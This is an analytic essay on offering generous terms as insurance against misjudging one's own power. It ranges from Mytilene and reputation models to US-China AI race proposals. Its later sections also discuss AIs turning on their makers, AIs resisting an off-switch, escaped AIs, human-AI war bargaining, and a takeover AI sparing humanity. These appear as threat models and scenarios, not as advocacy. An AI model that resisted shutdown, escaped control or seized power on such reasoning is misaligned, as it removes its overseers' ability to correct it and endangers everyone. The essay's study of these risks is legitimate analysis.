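Athens had debated the same question in 427 BC, after the city of Mytilene revolted and surrendered. The assembly voted to kill all the men and enslave the women and children, but met again the next day to reconsider. Cleon, who would later wreck the talks with Sparta, defended the sentence. He argued that Athens ruled by force, and that if it punished this revolt mildly, every other city would learn that it could rebel at little risk.

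Diodotus, who spoke against him, also appealed only to Athens's interests. He argued that no city revolts unless it expects to succeed, so harsh penalties do little to deter revolt, and they remove any reason to surrender early. A city that hoped for mercy would surrender once it saw it was losing, while it could still pay tribute, but one that expected a massacre would hold out to the end, leaving Athens to pay for a long siege and capture a ruined city.

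The assembly narrowly sided with Diodotus, and a second ship brought the reprieve just in time. The terms were merciful only by comparison, since Athens still executed more than a thousand men, pulled down the city's walls and took its fleet. Cleon's argument applies to rebels who weigh the risks and Diodotus's to rebels who overestimate their chances, and a dominant party may face both.

### Fighting the first to deter the rest

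*Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) describes how economists developed a model of Cleon's reasoning. In Reinhard Selten's original version, a chain store threatens a price war against any competitor that enters one of its markets. We can instead imagine a ruler with ten provinces, each of which decides in turn whether to stop paying tax. Everyone knows a war would cost the ruler more than the tax is worth. The ruler will therefore give in to the tenth province, because there is nobody left to deter. The ninth province can foresee this, so it knows the ruler has nothing to gain by fighting it either. The same reasoning applies back to the first province, so all ten stop paying.

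Real rulers often fight anyway. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, explained this by supposing that challengers do not know what kind of ruler they face. Some rulers gain from fighting, and weaker ones can imitate them by fighting too.

Treisman's simplified model has two provinces. Suppose each owes a tax of 3 and a fight costs each side 2. A strong ruler can collect the tax by force, but a weak one collects nothing. Both provinces think there is a 70% chance that the ruler is strong.

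If the first province refuses to pay, a weak ruler who fights it loses 2. The second province learns nothing from this, because a strong ruler would have fought too. If it also refused, it would have a 70% chance of losing 5, an average loss of 3.5, so it prefers to pay the 3. The weak ruler therefore gains 1 overall. If the ruler had given in to the first province, the second would have recognised the weakness and refused as well, and the ruler would have got nothing. The first province can foresee the fight and has reason to pay too, so the weak ruler may never have to fight.

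The risk that generous terms signal weakness is a serious problem for the insurance argument. A ruler who privately suspects that their advantage isn't real may do better to refuse all concessions than to offer them as insurance, as long as others still believe in that advantage.

### What happens after a government concedes

Separatist movements offer a way to test this model, because many countries contain several groups that might demand autonomy or independence. *Building Reputation* (Walter 2006) examined movements from 1956 to 2002. Governments were less likely to accommodate a movement when their country had more ethnic groups and when the land those groups might later claim was more valuable. Governments that refused also faced fewer challenges afterwards. Walter's companion paper, *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (2006), found that ethnic groups were more likely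 to seek self-determination if their government had already accommodated another group.

Walter later used Indonesia as an example in the book *Reputation and Civil War*, arguing that its government fought in East Timor and Aceh mainly to show the country's other minorities that they would suffer if they tried to secede.

Better data do not support the finding that governments refuse concessions because they fear further demands. *SDM* (Sambanis, Germann and Schädel 2018) lists 464 self-determination movements in 120 countries. Walter's main analysis covered only 86, overrepresented violent ones, and missed many concessions. Among 51 movements that appear in both data sets, Walter recorded no accommodation for 59%, while *SDM* recorded none for 4%, or 16% on a stricter definition. India, for instance, had created the states of Nagaland and Tripura for two groups that Walter listed as having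 received nothing. With the corrected data, governments that faced more potential challengers were no less likely to concede.

Sambanis and colleagues did not test whether concessions encourage other groups to rebel. Forsberg (2013) tested this for territorial concessions around the world from 1989 to 2004 in *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall*, and found no such effect within countries or across borders.

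*Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, by Bormann and Savun, is the most informative test. They followed 723 ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013 and separated concessions that governments made after fighting from those made without it. Only concessions after fighting were followed by more separatist wars, and the extra wars came from groups excluded from power. An excluded group's chance of starting a separatist war rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year after another group fought and won autonomy, but this effect had almost disappeared after ten years. The initial rise was nearly two points when the other group had won a place in government.

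These are large increases, given that Cederman and colleagues put the usual rate for excluded groups at only 0.66% a year.

Bormann and Savun think groups rebel after governments make concessions to rebels because they have seen that rebellion works. In the 1950s, India's prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru granted regional autonomy only to movements that rejected violence, and further demands followed without organised armed conflict. In the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists, and violent movements spread through the north-east. A rebel leader there said in 1989 that the government "agrees to negotiate only with those groups that show their force".

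The results may also explain why Forsberg found no effect. That study did not separate excluded groups from the rest, and its data began in 1989. Bormann and Savun found that autonomy concessions had set off new wars mostly before 1990, and power-sharing concessions only afterwards, but their findings were less certain under some of the more demanding statistical checks. Governments may also find it easier to avoid fighting in countries that are already calm, which would make peaceful concessions look safer than they are.

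The group that receives a concession may also demand more. *State Concessions and Protest Mobilization in Authoritarian Regimes* (Leuschner and Hellmeier, 2023) studies protests in 18 autocracies from 1991 to 2012 and estimates that the number of protests rose by 40% in the week after a government gave in to a demand.

They offer two main reasons: protesters' demands change as a movement grows, and protesters do not trust an autocrat to keep a promise once they have gone home. In Hong Kong in 2019, people first marched against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. By the time the government withdrew it, they had four further demands, and many feared the bill would return. If distrust causes much of the extra protest, a settlement with reliable guarantees should provoke less of it than a bare promise.

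### Conceding to save strength

Treisman objects that the chain-store model leaves out the resources a fight uses up. Suppose a ruler who has fought one province can take only half as much from the next by force. A strong ruler who fights the first province could then collect only 1.5 from the second, at a cost of 2, so they would not fight it. The second province knows this and refuses to pay. A strong ruler who gives in to the first province is still strong enough to fight the second, so the second pays.

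With the same numbers as before, the ruler's total gain from the two provinces is:

| Response to the first province's refusal | Ruler keeps full strength after a fight | A fight halves what the ruler can take next |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ruler fights | 4 | 1 |
| Strong ruler concedes | 1 | 3 |
| Weak ruler fights | 1 | −2 |
| Weak ruler concedes | 0 | 3 |

In the right-hand column, even a strong ruler does better by conceding, so the second province cannot infer weakness from a concession. A weak ruler also no longer gains anything by fighting to appear strong.

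This result holds only if the second province starts out thinking that the ruler is more likely to be strong than weak. Conceding also makes no sense if winning would strengthen the ruler, for instance by capturing valuable mines, or if the first challenger wants to destroy the ruler outright. But a ruler who expects later challengers to be more willing to fight has more reason to give way to the first, because a bluff would not work on them and the ruler will need the strength to fight them.

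Treisman's main example is Britain's treatment of the United States around 1900. Britain gave way to American pressure in disputes over the borders of Venezuela and Alaska and over the right to build a canal in Central America. The *Saturday Review*, a British newspaper, warned that constant surrender would only lead to more demands. But Britain was also worried about France and Russia, and it had 300,000 troops in South Africa at the height of the Boer War.

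When French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, two years after the Venezuelan crisis, Britain prepared its navy for war and France backed down. The chain-store model predicts instead that Britain's moderation in that crisis would have encouraged other rivals to challenge it. The *Philadelphia Press* wrote in 1896 that nobody in America had dreamed of attributing this moderation to cowardice.

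Treisman contrasts this with Spain under Philip IV in the seventeenth century, which fought to protect its reputation regardless of the losses and declined faster as a result. He offers the two cases as illustrations rather than tests, and a defender of toughness could choose others.

The usual example of generous terms inviting challenge is Britain's appeasement of Hitler. Concessions did not prevent war, but *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time* disputes the common view that British leaders naively expected them to. Treisman points out that Britain's military chiefs warned in 1937 that they could not defend the empire against Germany, Italy and Japan at once. As early as 1934, Neville Chamberlain had unsuccessfully proposed spending less on imperial defence to build an air force that could deter Germany.

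### Generosity as a sign of confidence

A party may even look stronger by being generous. In *Too cool for school*, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) call this countersignalling, or showing confidence by omitting a signal that weaker parties feel obliged to send.

They use the example of a job interview. Applicants have low, medium or high productivity, worth 400, 700 or 900 to an employer, and low and high applicants are equally common. Medium and high applicants both had good grades at school and can mention them at no cost. Low applicants would have to lie, and the risk of getting caught would cost them at least 300. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who always praises high applicants, never praises low ones, and is equally likely to praise or criticise a medium one.

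Suppose the employer believes that only medium applicants mention their grades. Each applicant can then expect the employer to value them as follows, after subtracting the cost of lying:

| Type of applicant | Mentions good grades | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Low (400) | 400 at most | 400 |
| Medium (700) | 700 | 650 |
| High (900) | 700 | 900 |

The medium applicant mentions the grades because, if they stayed silent and the boss criticised them, they would look like a low applicant. The high applicant can rely on the boss for praise and stays silent. The employer expects these choices, and no applicant does better by choosing differently, so the pattern can last.

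The pattern holds even if the boss is sometimes wrong. If the boss criticises a quarter of high applicants and praises a quarter of low ones, silence is worth 712.5 to a high applicant, compared with 700 for mentioning grades. If the boss is right about high and low applicants less than about 72% of the time, high applicants should mention their grades too. The pattern also breaks down if medium applicants stop mentioning their grades, because silence would no longer distinguish high applicants from medium ones.

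Feltovich and colleagues tested the idea with volunteers in 1995. Players in the role of high types often learned to stay silent when the other side had extra information about them, but almost never did so when it had none.

Crushing a small revolt can work as a signal, like mentioning good grades. A state of middling strength may need to do it because others might otherwise think it weak. A state whose rivals can count its ships and see its wealth can offer terms without looking weak. *False Modesty*, which studies a similar model, reaches the compatible result that keeping quiet about good news can work if others already think highly enough of the sender, but that everyone must disclose it if that opinion is low enough.

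Countersignalling depends on how strong the party looks to its rivals, whatever it believes about itself. If everyone shares the illusion that it is dominant, its generosity will look like confidence. But if its rivals have better information than it does, which is also when it most needs insurance, they will see a weak party making concessions.

### When generosity looks like fear

The more often strong parties make generous offers, the less such an offer suggests weakness. Suppose observers think there is a 70% chance that a ruler is strong, and that weak rulers offer generous terms 60% of the time. If strong rulers do so half the time, an offer lowers the observers' estimate only to 66%. If strong rulers do so just 10% of the time, it lowers the estimate to 28%. A generous offer therefore does less harm to a dominant party's reputation for strength if the party made similar offers when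 nobody doubted its strength.

Circumstances also affect how people interpret an offer. In a passage of the *Discourses* that Treisman quotes, Machiavelli warned that yielding to a threat usually fails to prevent war, because the other side loses respect and demands more. But he limited this warning to rulers with only one enemy. He advised a ruler with several enemies to give something to one of them to split the alliance, even after war has begun.

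Machiavelli's warning applies to concessions made under threat. The insurance argument also supports offering terms to rivals who have made no threat and may currently be unable to make one. Observers have less reason to see fear in such an offer, unless the party making it has just lost a battle or the terms are better than any strong party would grant.

### Are half-measures the worst choice?

Some writers accept that generosity can be safe but think partial generosity is the most dangerous policy. Their classic example comes from the Roman historian Livy. In 321 BC the Samnites, a people of southern Italy, trapped a Roman army in a mountain pass called the Caudine Forks. The Samnite commander, Gaius Pontius, asked his elderly father, Herennius Pontius, for advice.

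Herennius first told his son to let all the Romans go unharmed. When the Samnites rejected this, he told them to kill every one. He explained that the first course would win the lasting friendship of a powerful people, and the second would weaken Rome for generations. His son asked about a middle course, in which the Romans would go free but accept the terms of a defeated enemy. Herennius answered that this would neither win friends nor remove enemies.

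The Samnites took the middle course anyway. They disarmed the Romans, made them walk half-naked under a yoke of spears, and let them go in exchange for a peace agreement. In Livy's account, Rome soon rejected the agreement and took revenge. Many modern historians doubt this part of the story and think the peace lasted for several years.

In the second book of the *Discourses*, Machiavelli uses the story of the Samnites and the Romans to argue against middle courses. He thinks a ruler should treat conquered people either so well that they have no reason to harm him or so harshly that they can't. The Samnites did neither, and left the Romans angry and able to fight.

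By releasing the Roman army, the Samnites gave up almost everything they had gained, and they got little protection in return. Humiliating the army made the Romans less willing to keep the agreement and more eager for reprisals. Sparta made a similar mistake with the terms it imposed on Athens in 404 BC. Within about ten years the Athenians were fighting Sparta again and rebuilding their walls.

This is a good argument against humiliating people before releasing them, but not against every limited offer. Giving a rival regional autonomy instead of a share in central government is also a middle course, and it may satisfy the rival while conceding much less. Destroying the Roman army was also less safe than Herennius made it sound, because Rome could have raised another.

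Some modern evidence supports the warning. Leuschner and Hellmeier cite a study of Iran's 1979 revolution in which a mixture of concessions and repression increased opposition activity. Bormann and Savun found that new separatist wars by other groups became much more likely after governments defeated rebels and then gave them autonomy. One possible reason is that other groups learn that even a failed rebellion brings rewards. This complicates the case for winning first and including the losers afterwards, since inclusion may calm the losers but encourage other groups to rebel.

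### Adding the risk to the premium

In the original break-even formula, the premium, c, covers only what the dominant party gives to the rival it includes. If that generosity provokes other challenges, c should also cover the average loss from those challenges.

Suppose a party ends a war by giving one group autonomy, at a premium of 5% and with half coverage, while three other excluded groups are watching. A rough calculation from Bormann and Savun's estimates suggests that each would become about six percentage points more likely to start a war at some point in the next ten years. If each war would cost the dominant party a tenth of everything at stake, the average extra loss is

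3 × 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.018

or about 2% of everything. The premium rises from 5% to 7%, and the break-even chance of error from about 9.5% to 13%. If each war would cost half of everything, the premium would be about 14% and the break-even chance about 25%.

The risk of inviting challenges therefore makes an inclusive settlement less attractive as insurance, sometimes much less, but doesn't rule it out. If the settlement makes another war with the included group less likely, the party should subtract the average loss this avoids from the average loss that new challenges would add. If the party makes the offer before any fighting, Bormann and Savun's results suggest that the extra risk from other groups may be close to zero.

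### Offers that invite fewer challenges

The timing of an offer seems to matter most. Governments that make concessions before anyone rebels avoid teaching other groups that rebellion wins concessions. This is often possible, since most of the 296 concessions in Bormann and Savun's data went to groups that had not fought. But a government that feels secure may see no reason to act so early.

Conditions can help for the same reason. If a dominant party negotiates only with movements that reject violence, as Nehru did, it gives others a reason to stay peaceful. It can also ask for disarmament or tribute, but the story of the Caudine Forks is a warning against conditions that mainly shame the other side.

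The dominant party should make offers while its strength is visible and keep enough of it to meet the next challenger. Britain could give way over Venezuela partly because its navy was still free to face the French. Conceding the means of deterrence, such as ships or fortresses, removes this protection.

Finally, the dominant party has to consider how other groups will react to a concession. Groups that already had autonomy or a share of government were no more likely to start a separatist war when another group won a concession, so one solution is to include several groups at once, though this means conceding more. A secret concession would keep other groups from finding out, but outsiders could not then hold the rival to its side of the bargain. A third option is to base the concession on something that other groups cannot claim. Sambanis and colleagues point out that independence for Puerto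 Rico, a US territory, would not necessarily set a precedent for Texas, a state.

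## Does the argument survive if AI gives one side overwhelming power?

The insurance argument needs a dominant party that might be wrong about its strength. Suppose advanced AI gave one country or company power that nobody could challenge, and its leaders had good reason to know it. Their chance of error would approach zero, and so would the largest share that the argument could justify giving away. With half coverage and no reprisals, the limit falls as follows (author's own calculation, with illustrative chances):

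| Situation | Chance of error | Largest justified premium |
|---|---|---|
| The odds are open | 50% | 33% |
| One side seems to lead | 10% | 5.3% |
| One side has a commanding lead | 1% | 0.5% |
| Control looks complete | 0.01% | 0.005% |

In the bottom row, the leader would give up at most $50 of every $1 million. Whether the argument has any force therefore depends on when the leader makes its offer, and writers on AI disagree about when that should be.

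### The case for winning first

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner recommends that the United States build a lead of perhaps two years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, he thinks it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of the technology and promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. He models the deal on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which American military power ultimately upholds.

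Aschenbrenner compares the advantage he expects from superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition beat it in a ground war of 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let the leader find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons.

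Aschenbrenner's greatest fear is a dictatorship that never ends. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could turn against them, but robots would obey a single ruler. He says he does not know what the right values are, and he wants democracies to win because they can correct their mistakes.

He considers an early treaty fanciful. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, cheating could give one side overwhelming power. A secure lead would also let the United States pause for six months to make its systems safe, which would be much harder with a rival two months behind.

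Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar case in *2028* (2026). It wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, partly through tighter export controls on AI chips. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and expects them to go best when the American advantage is large. Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. The company also warns against calling the competition a race, because there may be no point at which one side has conclusively won. If so, the leader can never be certain of its position, and the insurance argument still partly holds.

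Official policy shows little sign of a settlement. China's government called in 2025 for international cooperation on AI development and regulation, while the Trump administration's AI Action Plan emphasises exporting American AI technology. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the kind of rules China proposes would mostly disadvantage the United States. It says China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements and using its power to escape their obligations.

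### The trouble with waiting

Aschenbrenner's deal would come when the United States needed insurance least. He openly gives a motive other than insurance, which is to win over rivals who might otherwise enter a standoff with the United States or make a last-ditch attempt to sabotage its project.

Offering China non-interference only once American victory is clear might not work. China would have to trust a promise from a state that could destroy its armed forces without heavy losses, and it might attack before the American lead became clear. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to disable enemy data centres during this period. The offer would therefore come after much of the danger it is meant to prevent.

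American leaders would also have to recognise when victory was clear, and Friedman's survey of security officials suggests that feeling certain is a poor sign of being right. Even a large technological lead might leave the other side able to retaliate. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise every nuclear weapon, and that dozens of warheads might survive the attempt.

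The right moment may also never come. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, well short of the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner hoped for. But Anthropic expects the gap to widen if the government acts, since one analysis it cites suggests that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia.

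### A deal before superintelligence

Forethought favours settling early because there is more to gain from a bargain while it is still unclear who will come out ahead. The most detailed plan for doing so is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants a deal among all the major powers, beginning with a "verified slowdown" by these two.

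*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) sets out the plan's four principles. The parties would ban the runaway progress that could follow if AIs took over AI research. They would publish how they train their most advanced systems, let companies in several countries catch up, and make progress reversible in case the deal collapsed.

Their article accompanies an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group. He says the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, because China could read the recipes, but would keep its lead in computing power. He calls this a serious concession and suggests that negotiators could change the terms if Americans found them too generous.

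The plan protects each side without relying on promises, which is its main strength as insurance. Each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since the agreement, either with kill switches or because the buildings stood in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes the inspections in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The group estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. A secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

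The two economies would also have to grow at similar rates. Alexander calculates that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years, and America could easily crush China. The scenario therefore limits AI-driven growth to special zones that all the parties monitor.

Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls this a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI. Kokotajlo thinks the deal could not stay limited to two countries for long, partly because others control important parts of the chip supply chain. If he is right, those countries have bargaining power, which is a practical reason to share with them.

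The proposals differ most in what would protect the United States if it had misjudged its lead:

| | Aschenbrenner | Anthropic | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the United States makes its offer | When victory is clear | When it has a large lead | Before anyone has superintelligence |
| What China gets | Non-interference and peaceful benefits | Talks on safety and governance | Training methods, inspections and the power to destroy new American data centres |
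| Protection if the lead proves illusory | Little beyond China's goodwill | None from the talks themselves | Inspections and the power to destroy new Chinese data centres |

### Winning the race and losing control

A country that correctly expects to beat its rival may still not end up in charge. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on their makers under current conditions. Even if the AIs obeyed, a president and the head of an AI company might fight over who commanded them, and neither could count on winning. Frightened rivals might also start a world war.

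Suppose American leaders are 90% sure of beating China but have only an even chance of controlling the superintelligence they build. Their chance of both winning and staying in control is 45%. If they also face a one-in-five chance of losing power to someone at home, their chance of keeping power falls to 36%. They would then have a nearly two-in-three chance of ending up without power, compared with one in ten if they considered only the contest with China. These figures are illustrative, and the even chance of control is a guess in line with Kokotajlo's judgement.

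A settlement with China could protect against a rogue AI by making disaster less likely. It could not compensate for the loss afterwards, as insurance usually does, because China could not give back what the AI had taken. The settlement's value depends on whether slowing down would make AI safer. Kokotajlo thinks it would, but he still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%.

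Inside the Machine's *Panda vs. Eagle* argues, in reply to Aschenbrenner, that AGI may not be controllable and that cooperating with China would serve American interests better. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic agree that a close race is dangerous, but they disagree with Kokotajlo about the remedy. Aschenbrenner thinks a safe lead is more achievable than a treaty that both sides would keep, while Kokotajlo doubts that any likely lead would give enough time to learn how to make superintelligence safe. He argues that a few months would not be enough, and that even a decade might not be without help from trustworthy AIs.

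### Getting both sides to want a deal at once

Kokotajlo suspects that Chinese leaders currently believe time is on their side. They might want a deal if they came to fear losing control of AI, or if they realised that America's advantage in computing power would keep them behind. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?*, doubts that they will see themselves as losing. It puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. An eight-month gap may not be enough to make a rising power accept one of the most invasive agreements in history.

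One of the scenario's authors replied that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the United States would become keener. This explains why either country might want an agreement at some point, but both must want one at the same time. For that, each would need to think it might be losing, but rivals more often overestimate their chances.

Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games in which people play governments and companies. In quite a few, the American and Chinese players agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually after a superintelligent AI had already gone rogue. The players are not heads of government, and the group designed the games around its own concerns. Still, the results suggest that leaders could accept a drastic deal, but that they might look for insurance only after a disaster had begun.

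The critical essay also objects that Plan A explains how each side could wreck the other's computers but hardly mentions how they would settle a dispute before doing so. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers a promising but risky way for AIs to learn on the job. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree to ban it. Experts might disagree for months about whether a research project was dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. A country that relied less on AI might destroy everyone's data centres to gain an advantage.

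Another critic, Dave Friedman, argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared danger does not settle who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits or how to divide the gains. The scenario's author answered the first essay by saying that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. That is plausible, but a party that joins a settlement as insurance needs to know when it would be protected, and a dispute over what the terms mean could leave it without protection. The group itself gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

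### Supreme on Earth, weak in the cosmos

Suppose one side has won, its rivals have disarmed, and its control has lasted for years. It would have little reason to doubt its strength on Earth. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that even this side could be weak compared with powers elsewhere.

Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be distant civilisations, superintelligent AIs, gods, or the operators of a computer simulation we live in. He thinks such a host probably exists because there are several independent ways it could. For example, if the universe is infinite, it almost certainly contains civilisations far more advanced than ours.

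These beings could matter even if they can't reach Earth, because they could predict how we would behave and take that into account when deciding how to act in places they control. If we care about those places, we have a reason to act as they would like. Humans might also meet them one day, or create an AI that joins them. Bostrom concludes that humanity should approach the cosmos with humility and build AI that respects any norms the host may have.

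Mercy for a defeated rival is much harder to justify on these grounds. Nobody knows what the host's norms are, and Bostrom allows that they might give more weight to more powerful civilisations. He also considers a host made up mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control and share a goal, which might prefer our AI to escape as well. A ruler trying to please unknown powers would have to guess whether they wanted generosity, obedience or something else.

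Better information could also remove the reason for caution. Bostrom points out that some self-interested reasons to follow moral norms depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a more informed civilisation may not share. A superintelligence that learned exactly how its power compared with that of others might find that it had nothing to fear from them.

A related argument applies to an AI that has taken control of Earth. The AI can't rule out that its world is a simulation run by someone who wants to see how it treats weaker parties and will reward it for sparing them. Bostrom gives a significant probability to our being in a simulation, since advanced civilisations could run vast numbers of human-like histories. If an AI thought the same about its own world, it might see sparing humanity as worthwhile insurance, because it would give up little by doing so.

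Sparing humanity could take very little of the AI's resources. On Yudkowsky's figures, letting sunlight through to Earth would use about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. If the AI saw a one-in-a-million chance that it was being tested in this way, and expected a reward equal to everything it already controlled, it could justify giving up about 2,200 times that much sunlight. It could not justify giving humanity a tenth of its resources, so this argument might secure humanity's survival but not a share of power.

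The main objection is that the AI can also imagine a simulator who rewards ruthlessness. If the rewards are equally large, sparing humanity would be worthwhile only when the chance of a simulator who rewards mercy exceeds the chance of one who rewards ruthlessness by more than one in 2.2 billion. No evidence can guide an estimate that precise, and a small change in the guess could reverse the conclusion. Someone would also need a reason to run these tests and the means to provide the rewards. A very capable AI might find good evidence that its world was real, and the argument would then give it no reason for restraint.

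### Humans as the overconfident party

A government that rules through AI has a more ordinary reason to doubt its own power, because the AIs may be stronger than it thinks. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model of war to this danger, considering AIs that have roughly human-level power, can plan strategically and have goals that conflict with human goals.

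Goldstein thinks humans are likely to overestimate their chances of defeating AIs. Many people doubt that AIs could ever become independent agents, and may keep treating them as docile tools after they do. In effect, these people would put humanity's chance of victory at 100%.

Suppose 100 units are at stake and a war would destroy 20. Humans who are certain of winning expect to get 80 from war, so they will accept nothing less in a settlement. If the AIs think they have a 40% chance of winning, they expect 32. The two demands add up to 112, so no division can satisfy both. If humans put their chance at 60%, they would settle for 48, which leaves 20 units to bargain over. With these numbers, peace is possible only if humans think their chance of winning is 85% or less.

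The balance of power would be hard to estimate accurately. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of victory, and researchers have limited insight into how AIs reach their goals. There are no past wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, and biological weapons would not harm a machine. Both sides would also have a reason to bluff.

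Even an accurate estimate might soon be out of date. AIs improve, sometimes suddenly, as companies add data and computing power, and they increasingly help build their successors. Humans would therefore face the same commitment problem as a state bargaining with a rising rival. Some of the most likely disputes are about power itself, such as whether AIs should accept an off-switch, which would make them weaker, or be allowed to improve themselves, which would make them stronger.

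Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth. He also proposes giving AIs a place in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a state of their own. Legal rights and political representation for AIs would be a form of inclusive settlement, with humans as the dominant party. An AI that owned property and could vote would have something to lose in a war. It might also have a reason to preserve a legal system that protected both it and humans.

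Giving AIs 1% of resources would break even at about a 9% chance that humans had overestimated their power, if the settlement protected only a tenth of what humans kept. Goldstein cites a survey in which the median AI researcher saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This suggests that the risk is large enough to justify small concessions, although the survey figure isn't quite the chance that humans have overestimated their power.

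There are serious objections to counting on this protection. Property and votes could help AIs overtake humans sooner, increasing the danger the settlement was meant to insure against. If AIs could copy themselves, equal votes might quickly put humans in a permanent minority. Rights may also fail to protect humans when humans most need them. Goldstein says that his model does not apply to AIs vastly more powerful than humans, and compares the situation to people treading on anthills. A bargain can protect humans while the AIs still have something to fear from breaking it, but after that humans would depend on what the AIs value.

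A cap on AI capabilities would therefore make rights better insurance, because it would keep the two sides close enough in power for bargains to hold. Plan A would set such a cap by pausing at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. Alexander adds that if any of these AIs escaped, people should be prepared to trade with them instead of treating them only as enemies.

### Decency without doubt

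Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, gives a reason for restraint that would hold even if one knew one's own strength perfectly. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips and would kill everyone to use their atoms. Carlsmith thinks humans should differ from Clippy in more than which projects they prefer. A decent person who woke up in an alien civilisation would not kill the aliens, even if they were weak and wanted different things, because their not wanting to die is itself a reason not to kill them.

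Carlsmith thinks some preferences don't deserve support. People may defend themselves against aggressors, and nobody is entitled to torture others at home. But liberal societies let people spend their own resources in ways their neighbours find pointless. He imagines law-abiding humans who love paperclips and fill their garages with them. Their odd taste would not justify taking their property. If they grew rich enough by honest means to control most of the future, he would consider the paperclips a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from murder or theft.

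He would extend this tolerance to AIs, at least to those whose interests matter morally. If a powerful group decided to give all of humanity a say in the future, it should probably include such AIs too. If having different values were a reason to exclude them, it would also be a reason to exclude many humans.

Tolerance also has practical benefits, but Carlsmith accepts that many of them depend on the parties having broadly comparable power. He thinks humans and AIs may pass through stages when their power is comparable, so he would not dismiss these benefits yet. He is particularly interested in arrangements that would give AIs a reason to cooperate from the start as part of a fair project.

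An appeal to decency works only on a party that cares about decency. Carlsmith mentions Yudkowsky's view that niceness is specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and will not appear in AIs by default. A ruthless human ruler might care just as little. The insurance argument can influence rulers like that, but only while they have something to fear.

For those who do care, the weakness of others does not excuse taking over. Carlsmith imagines a visitor to a peaceful civilisation that spends everything it has on paperclips. The visitor could take over and would much prefer a world full of fun. Carlsmith thinks the visitor should probably leave the paperclip makers mostly alone.
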